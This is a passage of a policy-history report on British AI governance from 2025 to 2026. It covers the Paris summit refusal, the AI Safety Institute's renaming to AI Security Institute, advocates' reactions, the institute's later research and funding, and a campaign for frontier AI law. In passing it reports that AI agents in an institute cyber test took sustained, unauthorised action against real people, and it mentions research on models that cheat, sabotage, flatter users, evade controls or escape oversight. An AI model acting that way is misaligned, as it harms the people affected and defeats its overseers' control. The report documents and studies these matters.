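Writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI gave the most developed criticism. They said the refusal appeared to come from strategic alignment with the United States and from Britain's existing preference for a less precautionary approach than the EU's. A government that already favoured light regulation would not have needed much American pressure to refuse.

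They also welcomed the declaration's "shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric", by which they meant the focus on existential threats at Bletchley. This shift troubled the extreme-risk groups. They preferred the declaration's attention to human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work, and thought its concern with market concentration answered a real problem, the dominance of a few large companies. They saw the missed opportunity in Paris as the failure of democracies to agree on how to regulate AI. Caroli reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but she lists him among those disappointed that leaders had neglected the growing risks of frontier models.

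Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the public interest foundation and the other institutions launched in Paris were far more important than the declaration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed the government's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility against the industry's need for energy, and wanted to keep opportunities to work with American partners.

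### The critics of the declaration

Gaia Marcus, Birtwistle's director, criticised the declaration itself. She said it "fails to build on the mission of making AI safe and trustworthy", or on the safety commitments of previous summits, and contained no tools for holding companies accountable for harm. Computer Weekly printed her comments in an article about the refusal, so they can easily be mistaken for criticism of the government's decision. But the institute had made the same points on 10 February, as UKTN reported, before Britain formally declined.

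Her position and Birtwistle's are compatible, because someone can find a document weak and not see why a government that agrees with most of it should refuse to sign. Marcus still saw promise in the summit's new coalition on sustainable AI and in its public interest foundation, provided the foundation had enough support and stayed independent.

Groups focused on extreme risks criticised the text more harshly. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, commenting on the leaked draft, called it "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul, and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". His main objection was that it did not mention superintelligence. His complaint about the abandoned commitments was much like Marcus's, but she wanted companies held accountable for harm to people, while he wanted governments to prevent a catastrophe.

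PauseAI's volunteers planned protests in about 18 cities, including London. In PauseAI's *Next International Protest*, the organisers asked delegates to work on treaties against existential risk and on international bodies to enforce them. In the Luma invitation to Parliament Square, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, they accused the French government of giving in to lobbyists and asked British ministers "to do better than their French counterparts". The events page listed seven people as going. The organisers wrote the invitation before the summit, and they were asking Britain to break with the French approach by discussing extinction openly, which would have meant more than withholding a signature.

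The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, came closest to defending a refusal to sign. Caroli reports that it called on countries not to sign because it considered the declaration extremely vague and unambitious. Its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration", according to the Taipei Times. The institute was advising all governments, not praising Britain's decision. In May, Tegmark told Euronews that the Paris summit had left the "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

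No British group focused on extreme AI risks is known to have defended the government with the same argument. ControlAI and PauseAI UK seem to have said nothing publicly about the refusal itself, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's view is unclear. Ministers had given such groups little to support. They said the declaration was weak on security but published no stronger text and did not ask other governments to revive the Seoul thresholds.

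In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called the leaked statement "vague" and "fluffy". He admitted that he and others in the AI safety community had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. He did not say whether Britain had been right to refuse. He advised against trying to put extreme risk, inclusion and economic growth back into one summit, because the mixture would weaken the work on each and increase tension between the communities behind them. He adapted to the government's emphasis on security by proposing separate cooperation on the security of the most advanced models, partly because the Americans would find it less threatening than rules for the whole economy.

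Critics of the refusal did not necessarily oppose the government's new priorities. Dudfield wanted Britain to keep its reputation for trustworthy innovation, which is close to what Starmer said he wanted. The Oxford academics rejected the preference for light regulation but were glad to see less attention to existential risk. Criticism of the refusal is therefore better evidence that an organisation valued international cooperation on AI's present harms, or distrusted ministers' explanation, than that it wanted to protect AISI's original mission.

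Silence about the refusal is just as hard to interpret, since Miotti had already called the declaration wasted and had no reason to regret that the UK didn't sign it. Organisations could also approve of the refusal for opposing reasons. UKAI welcomed it because it wanted energy for the industry and good relations with America, while the Future of Life Institute wanted nobody to sign because it thought the declaration would do too little to control that industry.

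## 14 February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It kept its initials and its chair, Ian Hogarth. Kyle also announced a team to study criminal uses of AI, closer work with defence scientists and an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic. His department added that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and most of the argument that followed was about that phrase.

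### What Kyle announced

In the UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The title linked security to growth and to the Plan for Change, Labour's list of targets for its term in office.

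The criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had said earlier that month that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for that purpose. The team was the clearest addition to AISI's work. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had expected AISI to test whether models could help cyber-criminals, but it had not mentioned fraud or child abuse.

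AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, on the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier AI, which could be used in medicine or in weapons. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle went further than the press release. He said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry that January. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He did say in general terms that in 2024 models had reached "PhD-level performance" on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model AISI had tested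 was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

The agreement with Anthropic came from a different part of the department, the Sovereign AI unit, which Matt Clifford had proposed in the Action Plan. The unit would work with the company on using AI in public services and scientific research. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government wanted similar deals with other companies, and that it would plan for changes in the workforce using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. In the press release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to finding uses for Claude in government agencies, which made the government a prospective customer of a company whose models it tested. He also promised to keep working with AISI on that testing.

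In his speech, Kyle was blunter than the press release about excluding bias from AISI's work. He said AISI's staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. He was treating bias as a matter of political judgement, whereas in 2023 his department had treated it as something to measure, like a model's knowledge of chemistry, and had suggested that AISI might build tools to look for bias in training data.

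### Whether the remit changed

Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", although his department called the announcement a "reset" in the same press release. He defended the claim on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, writing that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus" on risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). In a written statement to the UK Parliament the same day, he said that the name reflected the priorities AISI's staff "have always focussed on". He had already told ITN, in an interview that Brooksl reported, that he wanted to be "honest with the public" about what AISI did. A department spokesperson made the strongest claim, telling UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

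The table compares the department's founding paper with the documents that Kyle and his officials issued in February 2025.

| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Remit in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Test whether models help people carry out cyber-attacks or obtain weapons | Kept, with Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre as named partners |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Added, through the criminal misuse team |
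| Bias and discrimination | Test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Excluded; other parts of the department to deal with them |
| Privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy | Test for all of these | Not listed as subjects for testing |
| Safeguards | Test how well they prevent misuse | Kept |
| Loss of control | Test for deception, self-copying and resistance to human intervention | Kept in Kyle's speech, letter and written statement; missing from the press release |
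| Results | Share with companies, governments and the public, where safe and appropriate | Share with allies; Kyle said he could not discuss them publicly |

The spokesperson's "never" is wrong about bias, which the founding paper listed under "Evaluation priorities". The Independent's article *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* cited Rishi Sunak's promise that AISI would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. AISI's leaders acted on the promise. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining as a research director to lead work on societal impacts. According to Meyer, AISI also invited grant applications on subjects such as the danger that AI might reinforce social biases in transport or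 emergency services. Before it was renamed, the institute listed societal impacts among the areas it "currently prioritises".

Kyle's wording was more careful and easier to defend. He told Parliament that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. AISI's first technical results had left out societal impacts. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, which reviews work that included tests of 16 models, lists "the impacts on society" last among the things AISI tested for. Social harm was thus part of the remit but received less attention than the rest, and the renaming made that neglect a policy.

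AISI also edited its website. Politico's journalists noticed that AISI no longer gave "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models and now wrote of "societal resilience". It had also removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and had replaced "public accountability" as a reason for testing with keeping the public "safe and secure". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reproduced these findings. The edits are hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise that the work would not change, because they altered AISI's stated reasons for testing models.

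The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because the department had not given AISI any work on the subject in 2023. Kyle may have been speaking to an American audience. JD Vance had told the Paris summit that week that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and Tech Brew (2025) cited Politico's observation that AISI's new wording matched themes in his speech. Meyer thought the government was aligning itself with Donald Trump. Transformer approved of the change but saw it mainly as an attempt to please him. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary from that November, also treats the new name and the refusal in Paris as steps towards American priorities.

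None of this proves the motive, and ministers had other reasons to prefer the word "security". GCHQ's director had sat on the advisory board since 2023, and Kyle said he had spent his months in office watching AISI examine chemical, biological and radiological risks. He also told the conference that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, which would have pleased Washington even without the name change.

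### Objections from rights and accountability groups

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had found it hard to identify what ministers disliked in the Paris declaration, but he had a clearer objection to the institute's new remit. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes his statement at length. Birtwistle accepted that dealing with national security risks was "an essential duty of any government" and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". He objected to the exclusion of other harms, including bias and AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The government had promised to tackle a range of harms through AISI, he argued, and if AISI was no longer responsible for them, it was unclear whether anyone was.

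Birtwistle supported his case with the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes harm from bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well established. Kyle had quoted the same report in Munich, but for its warning that danger might come from AI models themselves.

The government replied to Birtwistle in stages. Meyer asked who would now monitor AI for bias but had received no answer when his article came out. The spokesperson told UKTN that the government would support "market innovation and regulators". On 24 February Kyle named two programmes: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, the checking of suppliers' claims. As he described them, neither programme would test frontier models for discrimination before release, which AISI had been in a position to do. The regulators had learned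 in January that ministers wanted them to report on how they had helped innovation and growth.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already questioned AISI's effectiveness and criticised its reliance on voluntary testing in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In February 2025, Birtwistle defended the principle that the state should consider harms from biased systems when it examines advanced AI, but he did not claim that AISI had protected people from them.

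Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, who had criticised the refusal in Paris, called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He was mainly concerned about transparency, especially about the data that companies use to train their models. He thought it "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of making AI safe, because the public would trust AI only if it was secure and open to scrutiny. Full Fact told UKTN that it would contact the department and AISI about the change.

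Birtwistle and Dudfield opposed the narrowing of AISI's remit, but both appealed to public attitudes, as ministers did. The government claimed in its press release that a "revitalised" AISI would strengthen public confidence and so encourage people to adopt AI. Dudfield said public confidence depended on transparency. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, while Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", and neither cited a survey.

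### Objections about defence and about growth

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the AI industry's power, agreed that security mattered but questioned whether the government understood it. AI companies had recently announced plans to use their frontier models in national security work, and she took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was also turning its attention to military uses. She warned that using frontier AI in defence could make a country less secure, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it.

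Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but she wanted independent evaluation of the kind that engineers apply to safety-critical systems, "insulated from industry partnerships". She did not mention the government's agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, but it was the kind of relationship she had in mind. The Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement, which gave AISI some distance from it. But both bodies answered to Kyle, and AISI still depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

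Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation disliked the announcement for the opposite reason. She had complained in January of an "excessive focus on AI safety", and she called the change a "missed opportunity" in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), a statement published by the centre's parent organisation, ITIF. She wanted ministers to create an "AI Solutions Institute" to collect and spread good practice in using AI. She argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on faster adoption, and that an institute for "narrow AI risk" had little to offer them under either name.

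Bhatti agreed with Kyle that AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. She wrote that giving up its commitment to consider bias and disinformation therefore achieved little. She was judging AISI by what it had mostly done rather than, as Birtwistle did, by what the government had promised.

### How people worried about extreme risk read the change

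Officials had left loss of control out of the press release, and journalists working from it reached opposite conclusions. Meyer thought AISI no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok". MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described AISI's role as expanding beyond existential risks to include monitoring fraud and child sexual abuse. Both articles appeared just after midnight, before Kyle gave his speech.

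In Munich he said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, and particularly of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He raised the danger again in both documents of 24 February. Transformer quoted Hogarth as also saying that bad actors were not the only threat and that AISI took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

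Transformer, which many people who work on AI safety read, made the fullest case for the new name. It argued that the government was returning AISI to catastrophic risk, not retreating from it as critics thought. When Sunak founded AISI in 2023, campaigners and politicians had pressed him to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety. Combining the subjects had since made laws on catastrophic risk harder to pass, because American Republicans rejected whole packages when they disliked one part. Transformer called ethics and bias "very important" but "politically intractable in the near future", except for AI's effect on jobs. Its writer hoped that the work would be less divisive if ministers called it "security".

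This was a clear example of adapting, but its weakness was that the writer's evidence came from American politics. The need for Republican votes did not apply in Britain, where Labour had a large majority in the Commons and could pass a law on its own. His reasoning applied better to AISI's work with the Trump administration and American companies, because its testing depended on their cooperation.

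Some American groups were warier. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns things that might fail by themselves, such as aircraft or nuclear reactors, from security, which concerns attackers. All the harms in the British press release had a perpetrator. The centre argued that an institute that considered only misuse would be like an inspector who checked the pilot and ignored the aeroplane. It was worried about AI systems that malfunction or deceive their operators while running water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets. Kyle had partly addressed this in his speech by saying that danger could come from the models themselves, but he did not say whether AISI would also study ordinary unreliability, which can do great damage without any loss of control.

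The centre was relaxed about the name itself and told American policymakers they could copy it, provided their own institute kept working on technical failures as well as misuse. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, took much the same view and thought safety and security went "hand in hand". In a statement included in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, which Chris MacKenzie published for the group, Carson said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

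Cybersecurity companies welcomed the new name. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, Suzanne Button of Elastic, a software firm, called it "a step in the right direction" and described the government's approach as pragmatic. She listed misinformation and the manipulation of public debate among the dangers that justified the change, but the department had not included either among the harms that AISI would now study.

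The British extreme-risk groups ControlAI, PauseAI UK and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience appear to have made no public statement about the renaming. They may have seen no reason to object, or they may have raised concerns privately with officials.

### Why the change divided advocates

In 2023 AISI covered, at least on paper, the concerns of both rights and accountability groups and extreme-risk groups. They disagreed about which harms mattered most but could agree that the institute needed money, staff and a secure legal basis. Kyle kept extreme risks in its remit but removed the concerns of rights and accountability groups, so the two sides no longer had the same interest in defending it.

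Groups focused on extreme risks could point to some gains. AISI would test models from more countries with more help from defence scientists, and the technology secretary had called loss of control catastrophic in front of generals and foreign ministers. Transformer reported that a few days earlier he had told The Times that the government still meant to turn AI companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. Rights and accountability groups were assured that other programmes would deal with bias.

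The political argument for the change made the division worse. If Transformer was right that concern about bias had made it harder to act on catastrophic risk, then groups focused on extreme risk benefited when those focused on bias lost out. Any extreme-risk group that accepted this reasoning would have had little reason to join Birtwistle in asking ministers to restore the old remit.

However, the extreme-risk groups' position was weaker than it looked. Loss of control does not fit easily under "security", because it can happen without an attacker, and Kyle had to argue separately for including it. He could also drop it later without asking Parliament, as he had just dropped bias, because AISI still had no basis in statute.

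The new boundary was also difficult to apply. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), published at the end of that month, describes the two fields as often overlapping. For example, a foreign government that uses a chatbot to mislead voters is a security threat, while a company that uses the same chatbot to exploit lonely customers is causing a social harm, but a tester would measure the model's persuasiveness in much the same way in both cases. AISI still listed AI's influence on people's views among its research areas in mid-2026.

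### What the critics predicted

Few of the critics gave a date or a number, but several made claims that later events could support or undermine.

- Birtwistle told The Independent there was a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn public opinion against AI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Surveys could show a loss of trust, though it would be harder to show that bias had caused it.
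- He also warned that harms the government had once promised to tackle would go unaddressed. He would be wrong if another public body began to test advanced models for discrimination, or if AISI quietly went on doing so.
- Dudfield predicted that if ministers turned away from the question of training data, they would in effect leave those decisions to "the most powerful internet platforms". A legal duty on companies to disclose their training data would count against him. He also expected Britain to lose influence over the international debate.
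- Khlaaf feared that officials would use superficial checks to give defence systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. This is the hardest prediction to test, because governments rarely publish their evaluations of military technology.
- The Center for AI Policy feared that AISI would neglect systems that fail or deceive without a human attacker. AISI's published research would show fairly quickly whether it had.
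- Bhatti thought the government had only drawn attention to AISI's "limited relevance". If she was right, companies and foreign governments would gradually lose interest in working with it.

Transformer, which supported the change, predicted that other governments would follow Britain and talk much less about "AI safety" and much more about "AI security". In June 2025, as Opinio Juris notes, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The new name dropped "safety", as Transformer had expected, but used "standards and innovation" instead of "security".

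## What the renamed institute did, and who kept working with it

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, AISI published a list of the risks it would study. Readers can check most of the critics' February predictions against that list and the work AISI published over the next 18 months.

### Bias and social harm

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk: misuse of AI in cyber-attacks, misuse of scientific knowledge, crime, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, "human influence" (manipulation and deception), and "societal resilience" (risks that appear once frontier AI is widely used and interacts with the economy and society). The institute said it chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Bias was not on the list, although "societal resilience" is broad enough to include, for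 example, a biased model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications.

AISI's blog is better evidence of what its staff did. AISI published about 70 posts between the renaming and the end of October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. This is not conclusive, because AISI also publishes research papers and says some of its work is too sensitive to describe. But it would have had little reason to keep a study of discrimination secret.

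Research on other social harms continued. In September 2025 AISI reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In December it published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed the study among the year's achievements. In 2026 AISI researchers looked at why models flatter their users and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked. AISI therefore kept more of its old remit than Peter Kyle had implied when he left manipulation and effects on democracy out of the documents announcing its new name. It also continued to work on privacy, but mainly as a security problem. In July 2025 it and its foreign counterparts tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information.

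Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had also listed jobs among the neglected subjects. In February 2026 AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The study is useful to a government that wants growth, but it does not show whether workers will keep their jobs.

AISI opened its first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, in October 2024 and announced the 20 winners in April 2025, after the renaming. The programme dealt with AI's effects on society, and AISI describes its aim on its grants page as resilience in fields such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Each winner could receive up to £200,000, so the programme cost at most £4 million. AISI does not appear to have run a second round.

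Work on bias therefore ended, or at least was no longer public. Work on manipulation and democracy continued under a new heading, "Human Influence", but on a small scale, since only four of the roughly 70 posts carry that label.

### Alignment and loss of control

Officials left loss of control out of the 14 February press release, but it became one of AISI's main subjects. More than a dozen of its blog posts are about overseeing AI systems, or about systems that cheat, sabotage work or act against their users' wishes. Under the research agenda, one team was to study whether models could get round developers' controls, and whether they were inclined to cause catastrophic harm or escape human control permanently.

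The AI Security Institute also had more people and money. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The largest new programme was the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from British and Canadian public bodies, companies and philanthropic funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's main funder, had spent on similar technical work in 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of high-risk science,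 was already spending £59 million on a bigger programme, Safeguarded AI.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

AISI and ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but it did not open as planned. AISI later posted a notice on the programme's website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

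### Who cooperated, and why

The best-known safety organisation to take a grant was LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is designing an AI system that would judge how reliable information is and explain its reasoning in plain language. Bengio, already one of AISI's advisers, also sat on the Alignment Project's panel of experts. AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and did not mention a role for the panel. The other two projects AISI highlighted came from university researchers, including economists at Yale and MIT and physicists and computer scientists at Stanford.

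Buck Shlegeris joined the same panel. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. The funders included the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Safe AI Fund. AISI's senior scientists came from the same field. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led teams in AI companies, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team.

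Almost all the reasons they gave were about the technical problem. The AI Security Institute quotes Shlegeris on the programme's front page as saying that research could "clarify the severity of these risks" and help to reduce them. Bengio wrote about a responsibility to keep powerful systems controllable. Irving said that alignment research was "not happening fast enough" to keep pace with AI development. None of them gave economic growth or national security as a reason.

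Ministers argued that safety would help the economy. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". The researchers accepted a narrower institute and worked within it, without having to make the economic argument themselves. They adapted in a weaker sense than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which told ministers that businesses needed clear rules.

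Working with AISI was easier for people who studied loss of control than for those who studied discrimination, because AISI was funding research on loss of control. The government partners AISI named in its research agenda were all security or defence bodies, whereas its 2023 founding paper had also mentioned the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The two campaigning groups, ControlAI and PauseAI UK, are not among the Alignment Project's funders or advisers. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence were not necessarily hostile to AISI, though. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a supporter of an international ban, praised AISI's research and proposed that AISI enforce the ban.

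### Independence from ministers and companies

Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and supported work on economic growth in that role. When she gave up both jobs in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", the areas ministers had set aside for data centres, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

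No published evidence shows that this changed a test result or delayed a warning. AISI's staff regarded closeness to government as an advantage, and their research agenda listed informing policymakers first among its "routes to impact". An institute outside government might have been freer to criticise the Action Plan, but it probably would not have had access to classified information or the prime minister. In November 2026 AISI used that access to warn Andy Burnham in a letter that AI might outrun people's ability to control it, a message unlikely to please a government that wanted faster adoption.

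Burnham had already partly solved the problem on his first day in office, in July 2026, when he abolished the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* noted that Narayan's job covered both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, so the same minister still promoted AI and oversaw its testing. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise departments at random. Burnham could move AISI in a day because it still had no basis in law.

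AISI's dependence on companies was harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund the £27 million Alignment Project, with OpenAI providing about a fifth of the money. AISI also needed both companies' permission to test their models before release. In February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked for evaluation free of industry partnerships, but AISI signed or deepened agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that year, and with Microsoft in 2026. Adam Beaumont, who became AISI's director after being GCHQ's chief AI officer, wrote that developers kept working with it because its tests were rigorous and reproducible. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, up from 16 in its first year.

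In September 2026 this arrangement began to fail. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it let similar American organisations test the model. The Financial Times broke the story, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* added that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American developers. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release. On 25 September, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from either company.

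AISI had asked for access for three years and had mostly received it, which was the best argument for a voluntary system. Matt Clifford had wanted any law to preserve the trust and collaboration that AISI had built. His case weakened in September, when Anthropic refused access even though AISI had kept on good terms with the companies.

A British law would not necessarily have settled the matter. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But in June 2026 the US government temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing two Anthropic models, and a company in that position could not obey both governments. It might not sell the model in Britain at all. A law would help most where a company is free to cooperate but prefers not to.

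### How the predictions turned out

Birtwistle was right about bias, since there is no sign that AISI kept testing models for discrimination or that another public body started to. He was only partly right about the wider range of harms, because AISI kept working on manipulation and on AI's role in elections. His warning that neglect of bias would turn the public against AI remains unproven. Ministers were still worried about public trust in 2026, but nothing in AISI's record links that concern to bias.

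Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact feared that companies would be left to decide what data to train on without public scrutiny. AISI did nothing to stop them, and its research on training data dealt with whether attackers could corrupt it and whether removing dangerous biology from it made a model safer, not with openness. The frontier AI bill, which might have included a duty of disclosure, had still not reached Parliament in December 2025. Dudfield also expected Britain to lose influence abroad, but he was mostly wrong. In 2026 AISI reached an agreement with Australia's institute, issued a joint statement with Germany, and remained active in the international network of testing institutes, which met in Seoul.

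Outsiders cannot judge whether Khlaaf's fear that officials would approve military AI after superficial checks is justified. AISI declined to describe its work on dual-use science in its research agenda, and it has published no safety assessment of a defence system.

The Center for AI Policy was wrong to fear that AISI would ignore systems that fail or deceive without a human attacker. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. The centre's worry about ordinary breakdowns in power grids and financial markets is more justified, because the grants closest to that subject were limited to a single round.

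For 18 months, the evidence was against Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, who had written of AISI's "limited relevance". Companies gave AISI models and money, and in 2026 the American testing institute worked with it to evaluate a Chinese model, Kimi K3. If British officials correctly understood Anthropic's refusal that September, the reason was AISI's nationality and not the value of its work, so the refusal doesn't support Bhatti's claim.

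The American institute dropped "safety" from its name, and the network of AI safety institutes later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither chose "security", which Transformer had expected other governments to adopt in place of "safety". Canada and Australia each have an AI Safety Institute. The British government also returned to "safety" when Burnham set out his plans for the G20 at the end of November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda.

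## The campaign for frontier AI law on national security grounds, 2025 to July 2026

AISI had to rely on companies' goodwill because ministers never introduced the law that would have given it powers. By December 2025 they had not published a draft bill or the consultation they had planned for that spring. They announced no postponement, so the delay has no official date. On 8 January 2026 Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that the law had been due in the current session of Parliament, which was almost over, and that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

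Officials said that Britain already regulated AI and that they had to avoid hindering innovation. Campaigners suspected that the government's reluctance to legislate had more to do with industry lobbying and American opposition to strict rules. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), which relays an investigation by The Guardian, gives both explanations. They are compatible, because a government that feared losing American investment would also talk about protecting innovation.

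ControlAI built its British campaign on this delay. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is far more than Labour offered, but it mainly asked parliamentarians to support what Labour had promised. To make that case, it appealed to the government's own aims of growth and national security.

### What the signatories agreed to

Parliamentarians who back the campaign sign a four-sentence statement, which appears in full in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. In the first sentence, they note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This is easy to check, because the quotation comes from an open letter whose signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. A cautious MP can agree that these people gave the warning without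 being sure that it is right.

In the second sentence, signatories agree that "specialised AIs", such as those used in science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services". These are also the aims of the Action Plan, in much the same words, so a Labour MP could sign without seeming to attack Keir Starmer's economic policy.

In the third sentence, the signatories contrast these useful systems with superintelligent ones, which "would compromise national and global security". This is the only danger they assert in their own voice, and they do so without hedging.

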